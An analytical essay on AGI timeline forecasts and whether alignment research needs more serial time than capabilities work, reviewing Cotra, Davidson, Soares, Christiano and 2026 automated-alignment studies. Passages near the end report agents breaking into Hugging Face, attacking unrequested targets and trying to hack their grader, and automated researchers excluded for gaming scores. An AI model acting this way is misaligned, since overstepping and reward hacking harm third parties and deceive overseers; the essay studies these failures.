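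These forecasters asked when a computer could run something like a brain. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, instead forecast when developers could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Her report on "biological anchors" estimated how much compute the training would take with 2020 methods, and then how soon cheaper chips, larger budgets and better algorithms would make it affordable.

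Nobody knew how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, so Cotra estimated it from several biological quantities, including the computation a brain does in a lifetime, the size of the brain and the genome, and all the computation evolution did in producing the brain. For some of these, she also had to guess how long the system must act before it can learn whether it did well. Her estimates ranged from about 10²⁴ to 10⁵² operations. She then weighted and combined them. According to Epoch AI, this gave an 8 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47 per cent by 2050 and 78 per cent by 2100.

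In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, suggested a way to estimate the requirement without biology. He asked what developers could have built in 2020 with a trillion times more compute but no new ideas. He imagined them training a vastly larger language model, training an agent on an enormous number of games, or running an artificial evolution, and he thought something transformative would very probably result.

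The answer to this question shows whether a reader accepts the prosaic claim. A reader who answers "no" thinks that ideas are missing. One who answers "yes" should also give smaller increases a fair chance of being enough, since it would be odd if exactly a trillionfold increase were necessary. For example, someone who gives a trillionfold increase an 80 per cent chance of being enough, and spreads that chance evenly over the twelve tenfold steps, gives a millionfold increase a 40 per cent chance.

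Sceptics can fairly reply that imagining a trillionfold increase makes it easy to overlook how much somebody would still have to work out. Benson-Tilsen objected to artificial evolution, for example, because designing a world in which intelligence evolves would itself take new ideas. Similar doubts apply to the other proposals.

### How the biological anchors have fared

Nobody has built AGI, so we can't yet check Cotra's main forecast, but we can check its inputs. Alexander reports that Cotra was close on how much companies would spend and how fast chips would get cheaper, but that she expected algorithms to improve by only about 30 per cent a year. Epoch AI estimates 200 per cent. Over ten years, algorithms would become about 14 times as efficient at Cotra's rate and about 59,000 times as efficient at Epoch AI's.

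Cotra's main source was a study of image recognition by Hernandez and Brown. They retrained six models from 2012 to 2019 and found that the best needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet to match its results, so the required compute halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could measure their progress on image recognition directly, but could not yet train a transformative system and see whether it needed less compute than before. She also thought transformative AI might require progress on several partly separate problems. She warned in her report that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

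Davidson's later model used Cotra's approach and added the effect of AI on research. In its original version, effective compute grew about 2.5-fold a year, according to *Takeoff speeds update*, which puts the actual rate at about 12-fold. For example, if developers needed a trillion times more effective compute than they had in 2020, growth of 2.5-fold a year would reach that level in about 2050, and growth of 10.7-fold a year in about 2032. Alexander reports that rerunning Davidson's model with Epoch AI's figures gives AGI in 2030.

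Alexander concludes that Cotra got most of the hard parts right but that one parameter ruined the result. He argues that, up to 2026, no paradigm shift had made her way of measuring progress useless. Using compute for reasoning was a real change in 2024, but he considers it too small to count as a paradigm shift.

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* disagrees on both points. Reasoning gave developers a new way to turn compute into ability, which the essay counts as the kind of change Yudkowsky had said would upset the forecast. One reader defended Cotra, arguing that long reasoning quickly becomes more expensive than hiring people, so it adds much less than the enormous increases in pretraining did. People grading old forecasts therefore have the same dispute over what counts as an insight.

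The essay also objects to the anchors. Multiplying five rough guesses, each off by about a factor of two, typically gives a combined error of less than fivefold, but the method fails if one guess is unrelated to the thing it is meant to estimate. More than 90 per cent of the computation in the evolution anchor took place in nematodes, which are tiny worms, and it is hard to see what that figure has to do with training an AI. Alexander answers that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and that the forecast barely changes if we keep only the most plausible one. This shows that the evolution anchor did little to distort the forecast, but neither his answer nor the good record of the other inputs shows that the remaining anchor is right.

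Early on, the blogger Nostalgebraist pointed out that Cotra's forecast for algorithms rested on one paper about image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, observed that she had entered core quantities as single values instead of ranges, which made the forecast too confident. The forecast gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as those that many forecasters now consider most likely.

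In 2022, Cotra moved her median to 2040, partly because she had become more confident that scaling deep learning would be enough. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she wrote that the software engineering forecasts she had made in January seemed much too conservative a month later.

### Forecasts from insights and past failures

In 2018 the Median Group, a small research group, built a model for people who think AGI depends on new insights. The group listed AI discoveries that it judged at least as significant as the LSTM and fitted a straight line to the number found since 1945. A user estimates what fraction of the necessary insights researchers have already found, or accepts a broad default distribution, and the model estimates when they will find the rest.

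If AGI needs further serial research, the timeline depends almost entirely on what fraction of the necessary insights researchers have already found. Suppose, for illustration, that they found 70 insights in 70 years. If those are 90 per cent of what AGI needs, about 8 are missing and will take about 8 more years at the same rate. If they are half, the rest will take another 70 years. Nobody has a good way to estimate the fraction, because counting the missing insights would require knowing what they are.

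The assumption of a steady rate of insights is also doubtful. Early insights may have been the easiest to find, so later ones may come more slowly. But there are many more researchers than in 1945, and they have better tools, which should speed things up. Assuming a steady rate implies that adding people changes nothing, which in effect amounts to treating the search as almost entirely serial.

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) estimated the chance of AGI without using compute requirements or lists of insights. He imagined somebody who had been in isolation since AI research began in 1956, and who learned each year only how much effort had gone into it and that nobody had yet succeeded. He then asked what chance of AGI this person should expect, defining AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

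He started from a rule devised by the mathematician Laplace for events about which we know nothing. In Davidson's version, if the chance of success in the very first year was 1/X, then after n years of failure the chance of success in the next year is

p = 1 / (X + n).

Laplace's own rule sets X at 2, which gives a 20 per cent chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036. But it implies a 50 per cent chance that researchers would succeed in their first year, which is absurd. Davidson looked at how often ambitious scientific projects succeed and preferred an X of about 300. With that value, the yearly chance after 64 years of failure is 1/364, and the chance over the next 16 years is about 4 per cent.

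The long record of failure lowered the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364. On this model, someone who gives AGI a very low chance must have thought from the beginning that it would take many centuries.

Davidson also tried counting attempts in researcher-years or in increases of compute. Both grow quickly, so more attempts fall in the near future, and the chance rises to 8 per cent with researcher-years and 15 per cent with compute. His overall estimate was 8 per cent by 2036, with a plausible range from 1 to 18. If nobody had built AGI by 2025, the estimate would drop to 4.6 per cent.

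Davidson then considered what happens if AGI requires several steps that must follow one another. This makes AGI much less likely than in his simple model during the early decades of research, and more likely later. With ten steps, the yearly chance of AGI overtakes the simple model's after about 50 years of effort. The two models now give similar answers because Davidson assumed nothing about how many steps remain, and it might be only one. The need for serial research therefore implies that AGI is distant only if several steps remain. Davidson deliberately didn't estimate how many do, because that would require examining the state of AI.

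Epoch AI's review, written when these models were fairly new, lists their forecasts as follows.

| Model | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 8% | 47% | 78% | 2052 |
| Semi-informative priors | 6% | 11% | 20% | after 2100 |
| Insight count | 4% | 8% | 15% | after 3000 |

Epoch AI's staff also rated how much they trusted each model. On average, they gave half of the total weight to the biological anchors, 28 per cent to the semi-informative priors and 3 per cent to the insight count. Their review links the very long tails of the last two models' forecasts to futures in which AGI needs several unforeseen breakthroughs.

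Both models made AGI before 2030 unlikely, and nobody has built one, so events have not refuted either. But new events don't change their forecasts much. An AI that suddenly solves research problems in mathematics changes neither the list of past insights nor the count of years without AGI. Davidson offered his result as a starting point to adjust for other evidence, and there has been considerable evidence since 2021. His central case also assumed that spending on compute for the largest systems would reach at most $1 billion by 2036, which seems low when four companies plan to invest $725 billion in a single year. More spending means more attempts, and so a higher chance of AGI.

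A commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* raised the deeper objection that there was never a clear "first trial" of AGI to which one could give a probability. Davidson answers in the report that the model does not need research to consist literally of separate attempts, only a reasonable spread of beliefs about how much effort AGI takes. That spread still depends heavily on his choice of comparisons.

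### Current forecasts

The AI Futures Project forecasts the arrival of the "automated coder", a milestone short of AGI. It is reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the group's timelines slightly further.

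The model behind these dates uses METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder needs. It replaces Cotra's biological anchors with a trend in what AI systems can do. It has no separate date for missing insights, so it can represent a new idea only as a faster rise in effective compute or in the trend itself. This is reasonable if future ideas resemble those of the past few years. If Benson-Tilsen is right that long tasks with clear results leave out what matters, an automated coder could arrive on the predicted date while AGI is still far off.

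Metaculus, a website that combines the predictions of its users, had a median of 2039 for AGI in October 2022. In July 2026, it listed October 2032 for the "first general AI system" and August 2028 for a "weakly general" one. Forecasters don't have to give their reasons, so it's hard to tell from the median whether they think AGI needs new ideas. Many of them may follow the trend in benchmarks, which assumes that researchers will keep finding any missing ideas soon enough for the trend to continue.

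The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts is much more cautious. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, and the median for a group of forecasters with strong records was 2047. Combining the two expert figures gives roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050. Part of the difference from Metaculus comes from the study's definition of AGI, which requires an AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

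The gap between 2032 and 2050 could come from a disagreement about how long each missing insight will take, rather than about whether AI research is on the right path at all. Someone in 2026 who was sure that exactly three insights were missing would have a median forecast of about 2037 if each took 4 years on average, and about 2050 if each took 9. The institute itself has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress, although better benchmark scores need not mean that the remaining insights are close.

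Benson-Tilsen is one of the few forecasters who both give a number and say that ideas are missing. In a 2023 comment, he (as TsviBT) put the chance of AGI within the next 10 to 15 years at 3 to 10 per cent, and around the start of 2025 he wrote that he still held basically the same views. In the serial model, three missing insights that take an average of 10 years each give a 13 per cent chance of AGI within 12.5 years, and four give a 4 per cent chance. His estimate is roughly in line with these figures, although he did not derive it that way.

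## Whether alignment research is more serial than capabilities research

Alignment researchers need to finish their work before AGI is built, and whether they can depends on how much of that work is serial. The prosaic claim, that AGI needs little more than the scaling of current methods, is most alarming if alignment needs a lot of serial research, because extra people and money would then bring AGI closer without doing much for alignment.

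Soares thinks this is roughly the situation. The 2022 essay that contains his toy model gives a rule of thumb: alignment work is more parallel the closer it stays to observing how present systems behave, since many people can make observations at once, and more serial if it needs a theory of minds or the right concepts for thinking about them. His clearest example of parallel work is a very large number of people studying a finished AI system, with good enough tools for looking inside it, and together working out what it was thinking. He doubted that we would get that far in practice, and he placed much of the alignment research of 2022 somewhere between parallel and serial.

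### The argument from mathematics and physics

Soares argued mainly from the history of mathematics and physics. He thinks it is hard to produce something like general relativity, or Alexander Grothendieck's reworking of algebraic geometry, unless somebody withdraws for several years to rebuild the concepts. He also thinks that technical fields often build up around subtly wrong concepts. The next generation learns enough technique to grasp the problem while still young enough to approach it from a new angle, so it replaces the old concepts with better ones. He sees this pattern in quantum physics and in analysis, the theory behind calculus.

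If alignment needs three such rounds, Soares doesn't think they will fit into five years, however many people join the field. Five years would leave 20 months per round, and even the 25 years in his toy model would leave only about eight years, which he considers fast.

Soares was answering an imaginary capabilities researcher who plans to stop just short of AGI. This researcher expects the best minds to turn to alignment once there is a dangerous system to study, so that they do a great many researcher-years of work in a few calendar years. Soares doubted there would be much time at that point, partly because several groups would probably get there at around the same time and some would keep going. But even if the extra people came, he said, the plan would work only if alignment needed little serial research.

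The history of quantum physics gives a rough check on Soares's figures. In 1900 Max Planck proposed that energy comes in fixed amounts, in 1913 Niels Bohr published his model of the atom, and in 1925 and 1926 Werner Heisenberg and Erwin Schrödinger replaced it with the modern theory. Those are two rounds of about 13 years each, which fits Soares's view that eight years would be quick. However, the field was small and a world war interrupted it, so a large and urgent effort might have done the same work faster.

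### Researchers who do not stack

In 2023 Soares added that alignment researchers don't seem to "stack". If they did, a team four times as large would finish in about a quarter of the time. Instead, he said, each talented newcomer with a promising idea starts working in a new direction. Christiano's research, for example, did not speed up Yudkowsky's. Soares thought that helpers might make one such researcher about twice as fast. He considered the spread of directions healthy for a young field, but he also took the lack of stacking as a reason to think that alignment needs a lot of serial time.

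Extra researchers can still improve the odds of success in a field like this. Suppose each direction takes 20 years to explore and has a 10 per cent chance of being right. If ten people explore ten independent directions, the chance that at least one is right is 65 per cent, but nobody has an answer before the 20 years are up.

Alignment researchers' failure to build on one another's work may also be temporary. They disagree about what the problem is, but they may start to build on the same work once somebody clearly succeeds. Researchers in computer vision, speech and translation once used different methods, and most moved to neural networks within a few years of the first big results. Soares's observation is therefore better evidence about the state of alignment research in 2023 than about how long the problem must take to solve.

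### Replies to the argument

One reader pointed out that all of Soares's examples come from mathematics and theory, which are unusually serial. The reader argued that engineering is much easier to divide among people, citing the speed of technological progress in wartime. A defender of Soares's position replied that the choice of examples was no coincidence, because engineers can divide a problem once somebody has specified it, but nobody yet knew what aligning an AGI would involve, even in principle. If somebody invented the framework, the defender said, an enormous number of engineers could work in parallel on implementing it.

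Another reader thought the field already had some candidates, including iterated amplification, in which a person working with AI assistants produces better answers than the person could alone, and developers train the next assistant on those answers. Four years later, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, concludes that it is unclear whether iterated amplification and similar proposals would work for the research tasks that people find hardest to judge.

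A different objection is that nobody can tell in advance which work is serial. Doing the long serial work first makes sense only if we can identify it, and we may identify it through work that looked parallel. The history of physics supports this objection. As Bowkis and colleagues note, physicists widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a medium thought to carry light waves, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 forced them to give it up. A physicist who set out in 1880 to do the deep conceptual work first might have spent decades on aether theory.

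Some serial work also can't begin until AI systems reach a certain level. One reader gave the example of interpretability, the study of how networks work internally. Small networks trained on handwritten digits learn features nobody can make sense of, while larger ones trained on photographs learn features people can mostly recognise. If alignment depends on this kind of research, some of its serial steps have to wait for progress in capabilities, and delaying AGI would give researchers less useful time than the toy model implies.

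The most important reply is that alignment may not need a complete theory. Rough, practical methods might be good enough to align systems at about the human level, and those systems could then help to align slightly more capable ones. One reader called this "alignment escape velocity". Alignment would have to stay ahead of capabilities at every step, but the whole problem wouldn't have to be solved in advance. The reader admitted that this depends on capabilities rising slowly enough, and that in practice people would probably have to agree not to build systems they could not yet align.

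This plan replaces a few very long pieces of research with many short ones, but the short ones are still serial. Developers have to align and check each system before they can trust it to help with the next. Ten steps of three months each would take two and a half years, no matter how many copies of each system were at work. The risk of error would also grow with each step. If each had a 95 per cent chance of going right, all ten would go right only about 60 per cent of the time.

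### Whether capabilities need the same rounds

If young fields generally have to replace their concepts several times, capabilities research should have to as well. Benson-Tilsen believes something close to this, and on his view alignment researchers probably have decades before AGI. Soares's argument is so pessimistic only because he applies the history to alignment research but not to capabilities research.

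His reason is that people can build an AGI without understanding it. In a 2025 book, he and Yudkowsky describe modern AI systems as grown, not crafted. Developers know how to run the training process, but they don't know how the resulting network thinks. A commenter on his essay similarly expected people to build superintelligence before understanding what it consisted of.

Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine in 1712, but Sadi Carnot did not publish the beginnings of a theory of heat engines until 1824. In between, engineers improved their engines by trial and error, and they learned about safety partly from boilers that exploded. Soares and Yudkowsky think capabilities researchers can proceed in the same way but, like Demski, they doubt that alignment researchers will have the same chances to try again after a failure.

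However, the history does apply to capabilities if we look further back. In Sutton's account of AI research, people spent decades building human knowledge into programs before general learning methods replaced this approach in one area after another. That looks a lot like a field that grew up around flawed concepts. So Soares has to believe that AI research has already been through most of its rounds, which is the prosaic claim again.

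Soares's argument also depends on training being unable to produce alignment the way it produces abilities. Developers already make models more honest and less willing to help with crimes by trial and error, without a theory of minds. His argument holds only if these methods fail for systems much more capable than people, and no experiment on present systems can test that directly.

### Automated alignment researchers

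AI systems that do alignment research might not only add to the workforce but also shorten the serial parts of the research, because they think faster than people. In the first experiments, researchers gave them well-defined problems. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduced sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), political bias and some other faults in language models with minimal human help.

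Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) addresses the harder problem of how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In the experiment, a weak model stands in for the people and teaches a stronger one. According to *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel and shared their findings on a forum. Their score was the "performance gap recovered". If the weak teacher scores 60 and the strong model scores 80 after learning from correct answers, a strong model that scores 75 after learning only from the weak teacher has recovered 75 per cent of the gap. Anthropic reports that the agents outperformed human researchers. But people had already done the conceptual work of turning a vague worry about supervision into this experiment and this score.

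The broadest test so far is from August 2026. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 ten faults to reduce in small open models:

- sycophancy
- giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's rules
- obeying instructions hidden in data
- seeking power
- deception
- making claims that a source does not support
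- social bias
- violating privacy
- reward hacking, which means exploiting a scoring rule instead of doing what the user wants
- concealing uncertainty

Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read what the others had found, chose a method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results. A monitor checked the code, the agent trained the model for about half an hour on one processor, and a separate program scored it on three to five benchmarks. The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

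closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

The baseline is the model's score before the new training, and 1 is a perfect score. A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half of the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which lowers the score of methods with uneven results. If a method closes 60 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and 10 per cent on a third, the ordinary average is 43 per cent but the geometric mean is 33 per cent. They rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

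For all ten faults, the agents' top method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety had up to eight hours to develop each idea. They submitted 30 ideas, which covered seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on deception, compared with 20 per cent for the researchers.

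Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The people could not test and improve their ideas, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Some of the agents' lead is therefore luck. If 150 methods were all equally good and each score had a typical random error of 3 points, the top one would look about 8 points better than it was. The researchers excluded 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating, including 26 where an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. They also note that the strongest people in the field, with more time and better resources, might have done better.

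The agents seemed to build on one another's work, at least a little. In a test on sycophancy, they closed 23.3 per cent of the gap when they could read one another's results and 17.1 per cent when they could not, though each figure comes from a single run.

Another part of the study resembles one step of the escape velocity plan. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The trained model scored 65 per cent on an alignment audit, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. This is encouraging, but the early version had already received some alignment training, and the audit covered only the same ten faults.

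Soares would call all of this parallel alignment work. People had named each fault and built the benchmarks, and an experiment took half an hour. The agents also mostly used known methods. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of their attempts were versions of one approach already in the literature. Their success is little evidence about whether AI systems can find the concepts that Soares thinks are missing.

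Even for work like this, experiments may become slower. Chen and colleagues expect some of the harder faults to appear only after a system has worked on its own for days. With 150 attempts shared among five agents, each agent makes about 30, which would take three months if each attempt took three days. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

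### Choosing the question

The agents in the August study did equally well with and without a human idea to start from. *Aligning Autoresearch* (late October 2026) finds that people still play a pivotal role in AI-run research, particularly in coming up with ideas. This seems to contradict the August result, but the tasks were different. The agents in the August study received their benchmarks from people, while the task in *Aligning Autoresearch* was to create a benchmark, which means deciding what to measure.

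Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, argues that AI is rapidly taking over the technical execution of alignment research, but that the main bottleneck is work people still have to do: turning a vague concern into a precise question and judging whether the question captures what mattered about the concern. Africa did not expect AI to replace people in this work within 18 months of March 2026.

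Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful in his April 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* He sorts research by how people evaluate it. They can judge some work just by checking whether a number has gone up. In normal science they rely on experiments and mathematics, which have a good record of settling disputes. In what he calls conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, they can only think and argue. A lot of capabilities research is of the first kind. Alignment research includes some of that and a good deal of normal science, but parts of it are conceptual, and he worries most about automating those.

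Soares treats relativity as a model example of serial research because it took years to find. Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research, since physicists could test it. If AI systems could find such ideas quickly, Soares would have less reason for pessimism about the ideas that people can test, but untestable ideas would remain a problem however fast the systems were.

Carlsmith proposes automating the experimental work first and using it to improve how people judge the rest. For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then test whether physicists from other specialities, who can't judge string theory well themselves, can use the model to reach the same results. Methods that pass such tests might also help people judge conceptual work on alignment. He notes that experiments on AI models run at the speed of computers and that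 alignment experiments often need less computing than capabilities experiments, so in this respect alignment research may even be easier to speed up than capabilities research.

One reader of the essay objected that normal science depends on conceptual thinking too. The reader had found two figures for how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain chemical signals, about 1 millisecond and about 10. Repeating the experiments would only have confirmed both numbers. The reader thought they differed because one of the measurements rested on a mistaken assumption about what it measured. Carlsmith answered that if an AI system proposed this explanation, people could probably test it. The reader replied that people can check a flaw the system points out, but not its report that nothing is missing. This is a serious difficulty for alignment, where an overlooked problem may matter more than all the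 ones researchers have found.

Bowkis and colleagues add that more AI researchers may not make the evidence much more reliable. Suppose ten studies each conclude that a new system is safe, and each has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong. If the errors were independent, the chance of all ten being wrong would be about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same assumption, which has a 5 per cent chance of being false, and are all wrong if it is, the chance is at least 5 per cent. Copies of one model are especially likely to share such assumptions. In other sciences, researchers eventually find these errors when somebody builds on the result and it fails, but with a dangerous AI system that might happen only after developers have deployed it.

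Carlsmith thinks calendar time will remain extremely valuable even if automation works, because the same AI systems will speed up capabilities research. Suppose again that AGI is ten years away and a safe version fifteen. If AI made both kinds of research five times as fast, AGI would arrive in two years and a safe version in three. The period in which people could build only unaligned AGI would shrink from five years to one, but it would begin eight years sooner.

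## What each view implies for the value of alignment research

Alignment researchers have to choose what to work on without knowing how much serial research either side still needs. There are four possible cases.

| What needs long serial research | Who is ahead | What is scarce | Which work is worth most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Capabilities, while it has more people and money | Alignment researchers and computing | Experiments on current models, and recruiting |
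| Alignment only | Capabilities, by a long way | Calendar years | Long conceptual work, started at once, and delaying AGI |
| Capabilities only | Alignment, probably | Knowledge of what the AGI will look like | Work that will apply to unfamiliar systems |
| Both | Whichever has less of its chain left | Calendar years | Long conceptual work that does not also reveal how to build AGI |

Some invented numbers make the differences clearer. Suppose developers will have enough effective compute for AGI in 5 years and, if any insights are missing, will take 20 years to find them. In the two-date model, AGI arrives at the later of those dates. Suppose also that alignment includes 2,000 person-years of work that can be divided among researchers, so 200 of them would finish it in 10 years. If alignment also needs a chain of dependent steps, that chain takes 25 years.

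Suppose neither capabilities nor alignment needs a long chain of serial research, and AGI arrives in 5 years. Alignment researchers would finish 5 years too late, but another 200 people would let them finish on time. If only alignment needs a long chain, they would finish 20 years too late, and hiring wouldn't help. If only capabilities research needs one, they would finish 10 years before AGI arrives. If both need one, they would finish 5 years after AGI arrives.

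Soares expects something like the case in which only alignment needs long serial research. Others are closer to thinking that neither alignment nor AGI needs it. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Jan Leike of Anthropic argues that developers can improve their safeguards gradually along with their models. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left a job in AI safety because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work and thought current strategies would be enough. His view also implies that there isn't much work left to split among researchers.

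### Working on a system nobody has built

In 2016 Christiano argued that prosaic AGI should probably be the largest focus of alignment research. He thought researchers could work on aligning it nearly as well before it existed as afterwards, because the alignment proposals of the time hardly depended on details that developers had yet to fill in.

Christiano also put a limit on how much those details could matter. If the right approach to alignment depends entirely on which network design developers use, and the most likely design has a 40 per cent chance of being chosen, then researchers who assume that design will be right 40 per cent of the time. Knowing the answer in advance would make their work at most 1/0.4, or 2.5, times as productive. He granted that having the AI might make researchers several times more efficient for other reasons, but he didn't expect it to supply the ideas they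 lacked.

His own later work gives some evidence on both sides. Training on human feedback worked years before anyone had a chatbot to use it on. But some of the work had to wait for better models. When he tried the method on language models in 2017, using LSTMs, the prototype didn't look promising enough to scale up. He had planned to finish a proper version in the first half of 2018, and later judged that schedule too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5.

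By 2023 he expected most effective safety research to come when people could work with systems much closer to posing a risk. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, makes the point more strongly, comparing the study of alignment risks in 2023 models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Both remarks suggest that testing an approach properly takes a capable system, though they are consistent with the claim that people could look for a plausible approach early.

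Christiano also thought that work on prosaic AGI would be useful even if AGI still required one new idea. The eventual AGI will probably use many of the same techniques, so researchers will have to deal with the problems they cause anyway. He considered working with a concrete model one of the best ways to make progress, even for someone certain that the model would change.

His remaining reason was timing. He guessed that an hour of alignment work was worth perhaps ten times more if powerful AI arrived within 15 years than if it arrived later, because fewer people would have worked on the problem by then. Prosaic AGI was also much more likely if powerful AI arrived early, since there would be less time to find anything else. If the chance of powerful AI within 15 years is 30 per cent, early arrival gets a weight of 0.3 × 10 = 3 and later arrival gets 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, so about 81 per cent of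 the expected value of an hour's work comes from early arrival.

This weighting assumes that research can succeed in the time available. If alignment needs 25 years of serial research and AGI arrives after 15, an hour spent on that research achieves nothing, however few other people are working on it. Someone who agrees with Soares about the need for serial research should therefore choose work mainly for the cases where AGI comes late, even if they think it will probably come early. Christiano's argument favours work that people can finish sooner.

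### Whether findings carry over to a new kind of system

Christiano's second reason fails if the new idea changes the system so much that earlier findings no longer apply. Thane Ruthenis argued in 2023, in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, that we should expect this. Worries about AGI concern systems that plan in secret and pursue goals as people do. Ruthenis agreed with researchers who saw no sign of these traits in language models, but took their absence as evidence that language models were not on the way to AGI. Ruthenis compared studying language models to learn about AGI with studying the computer-controlled opponents in a shooting game from around 2000 to learn about language models.

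Ruthenis also described how the change could go unnoticed. A developer correctly concludes that current models are safe. Later the developer finds a small design change that removes some limitation, without realising that this limitation had kept the models safe. Everybody still thinks of the new system as a language model with a minor adjustment, and because earlier models had no hidden plans, nobody has tools to look for them.

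One commenter replied that "nearly no data" was too strong. An ordinary chatbot's good behaviour may provide little evidence about AGI, but careful experiments can provide more. Researchers now deliberately produce misaligned behaviour in real models to study it, and call these models "model organisms", after biology's term for species such as fruit flies. Ruthenis conceded that the title might have been inaccurate but kept the main point, that an AGI need not share the limitations of present systems.

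The same commenter argued that AI systems no smarter than people could still do a great deal of alignment research if they were trustworthy, cheap and a hundred times as fast. In that case, findings about current systems matter even if AGI turns out to be quite different, because people would need to trust the current systems to help align it. How much these systems could contribute depends on whether AI can do the conceptual part of the research.

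Events since 2023 support part of each position. Ruthenis thought developers could safely make language models a thousand times larger if they kept the same training, but developers then added reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Amodei, the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded them. As in Ruthenis's scenario, an apparently ordinary new training stage had made reassuring findings about older chatbots much less relevant, though in this case people noticed.

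But Christiano's 2016 description of the problem remained accurate through several changes of method. He warned that people knew how to use reinforcement learning to maximise a reward that a computer could easily calculate, but not how to make a system do what they wanted. Ten years later, in lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano 2026), he argued that training produces models that want high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. Penalties for cheating sometimes teach them to cheat more cleverly. His description did not lead to a reliable solution. The methods also all belonged to the same family, so its continued accuracy is weak evidence about a completely new kind of AI.

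Byrnes expects AGI to be a completely new kind of AI and wants to plan for it directly. In a reply to Dileep George, who researches brain-inspired AI, he argued that people should learn how to give such an AI good motivations before they work out the learning algorithm of the cortex. He thinks this order is possible because the two problems are largely separate. In his account, the cortex learns a model of the world, while the drives that make people enjoy food or want friends come mainly from the hypothalamus and brainstem. On this view, working out the details of the cortex would contribute almost nothing to alignment, so alignment researchers don't need to wait for them.

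George had suggested that people would notice problems and adapt as AGI developed. Byrnes answered that seeing a problem clearly doesn't guarantee that people will solve it. He also expects the new kind of AI to look unimpressive until nearly the end, which makes the order more important because researchers would have little time to study a capable version. So even if capabilities researchers still need a long time to find an insight, alignment researchers may be unable to spend most of that time experimenting on the system that matters. They would have to work on theory instead, which could turn out to be about the wrong system.

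### Alignment work that also advances capabilities

Many alignment projects also make AI more capable. A model that understands instructions better, for example, is both safer and more useful. Soares designed his toy model to answer the claim that such a project is justified if it advances alignment more than capabilities. He thinks most such projects do net harm.

Soares connected his argument to the older principle of differential technological development. Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2002 to mean slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies (Nielsen 2024, *Notes on Differential Technological Development*). Nielsen finds that well-informed people often disagree about which technologies are dangerous and which are beneficial. Bostrom's own paper listed superintelligence as a technology worth promoting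 because it could help protect people from nanotechnology.

The earlier numbers show when Soares is right. Suppose a project immediately completes 400 of the 2,000 person-years of divisible alignment work, which leaves 8 years of work for the 200 researchers. It also shortens the time until there is enough effective compute from 5 years to 4.

| What needs long serial research | Alignment without the project | Alignment with the project |
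|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 years late | 4 years late |
| Alignment only | 20 years late | 21 years late |
| Capabilities only | 10 years early | 12 years early |
| Both | 5 years late | 5 years late |

The usual defence of the project works if neither alignment nor AGI development needs long serial research, because the project gains alignment two years and loses it one. If only alignment needs long serial research, as in Soares's toy model, the project loses that year and gains nothing to offset it.

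The commenter who asked Soares about unaligned AGI pointed out that the lost year makes no difference if capabilities research is waiting for an insight. This is exactly true only if the length of the wait is fixed. In the earlier example, where three missing insights take an average of 4 years each, the wait is uncertain. Bringing the compute date forward from 5 years to 4 then matters only if researchers find all three unusually quickly, and on average AGI arrives about 38 days sooner. If no insight is missing, AGI arrives a full year sooner.

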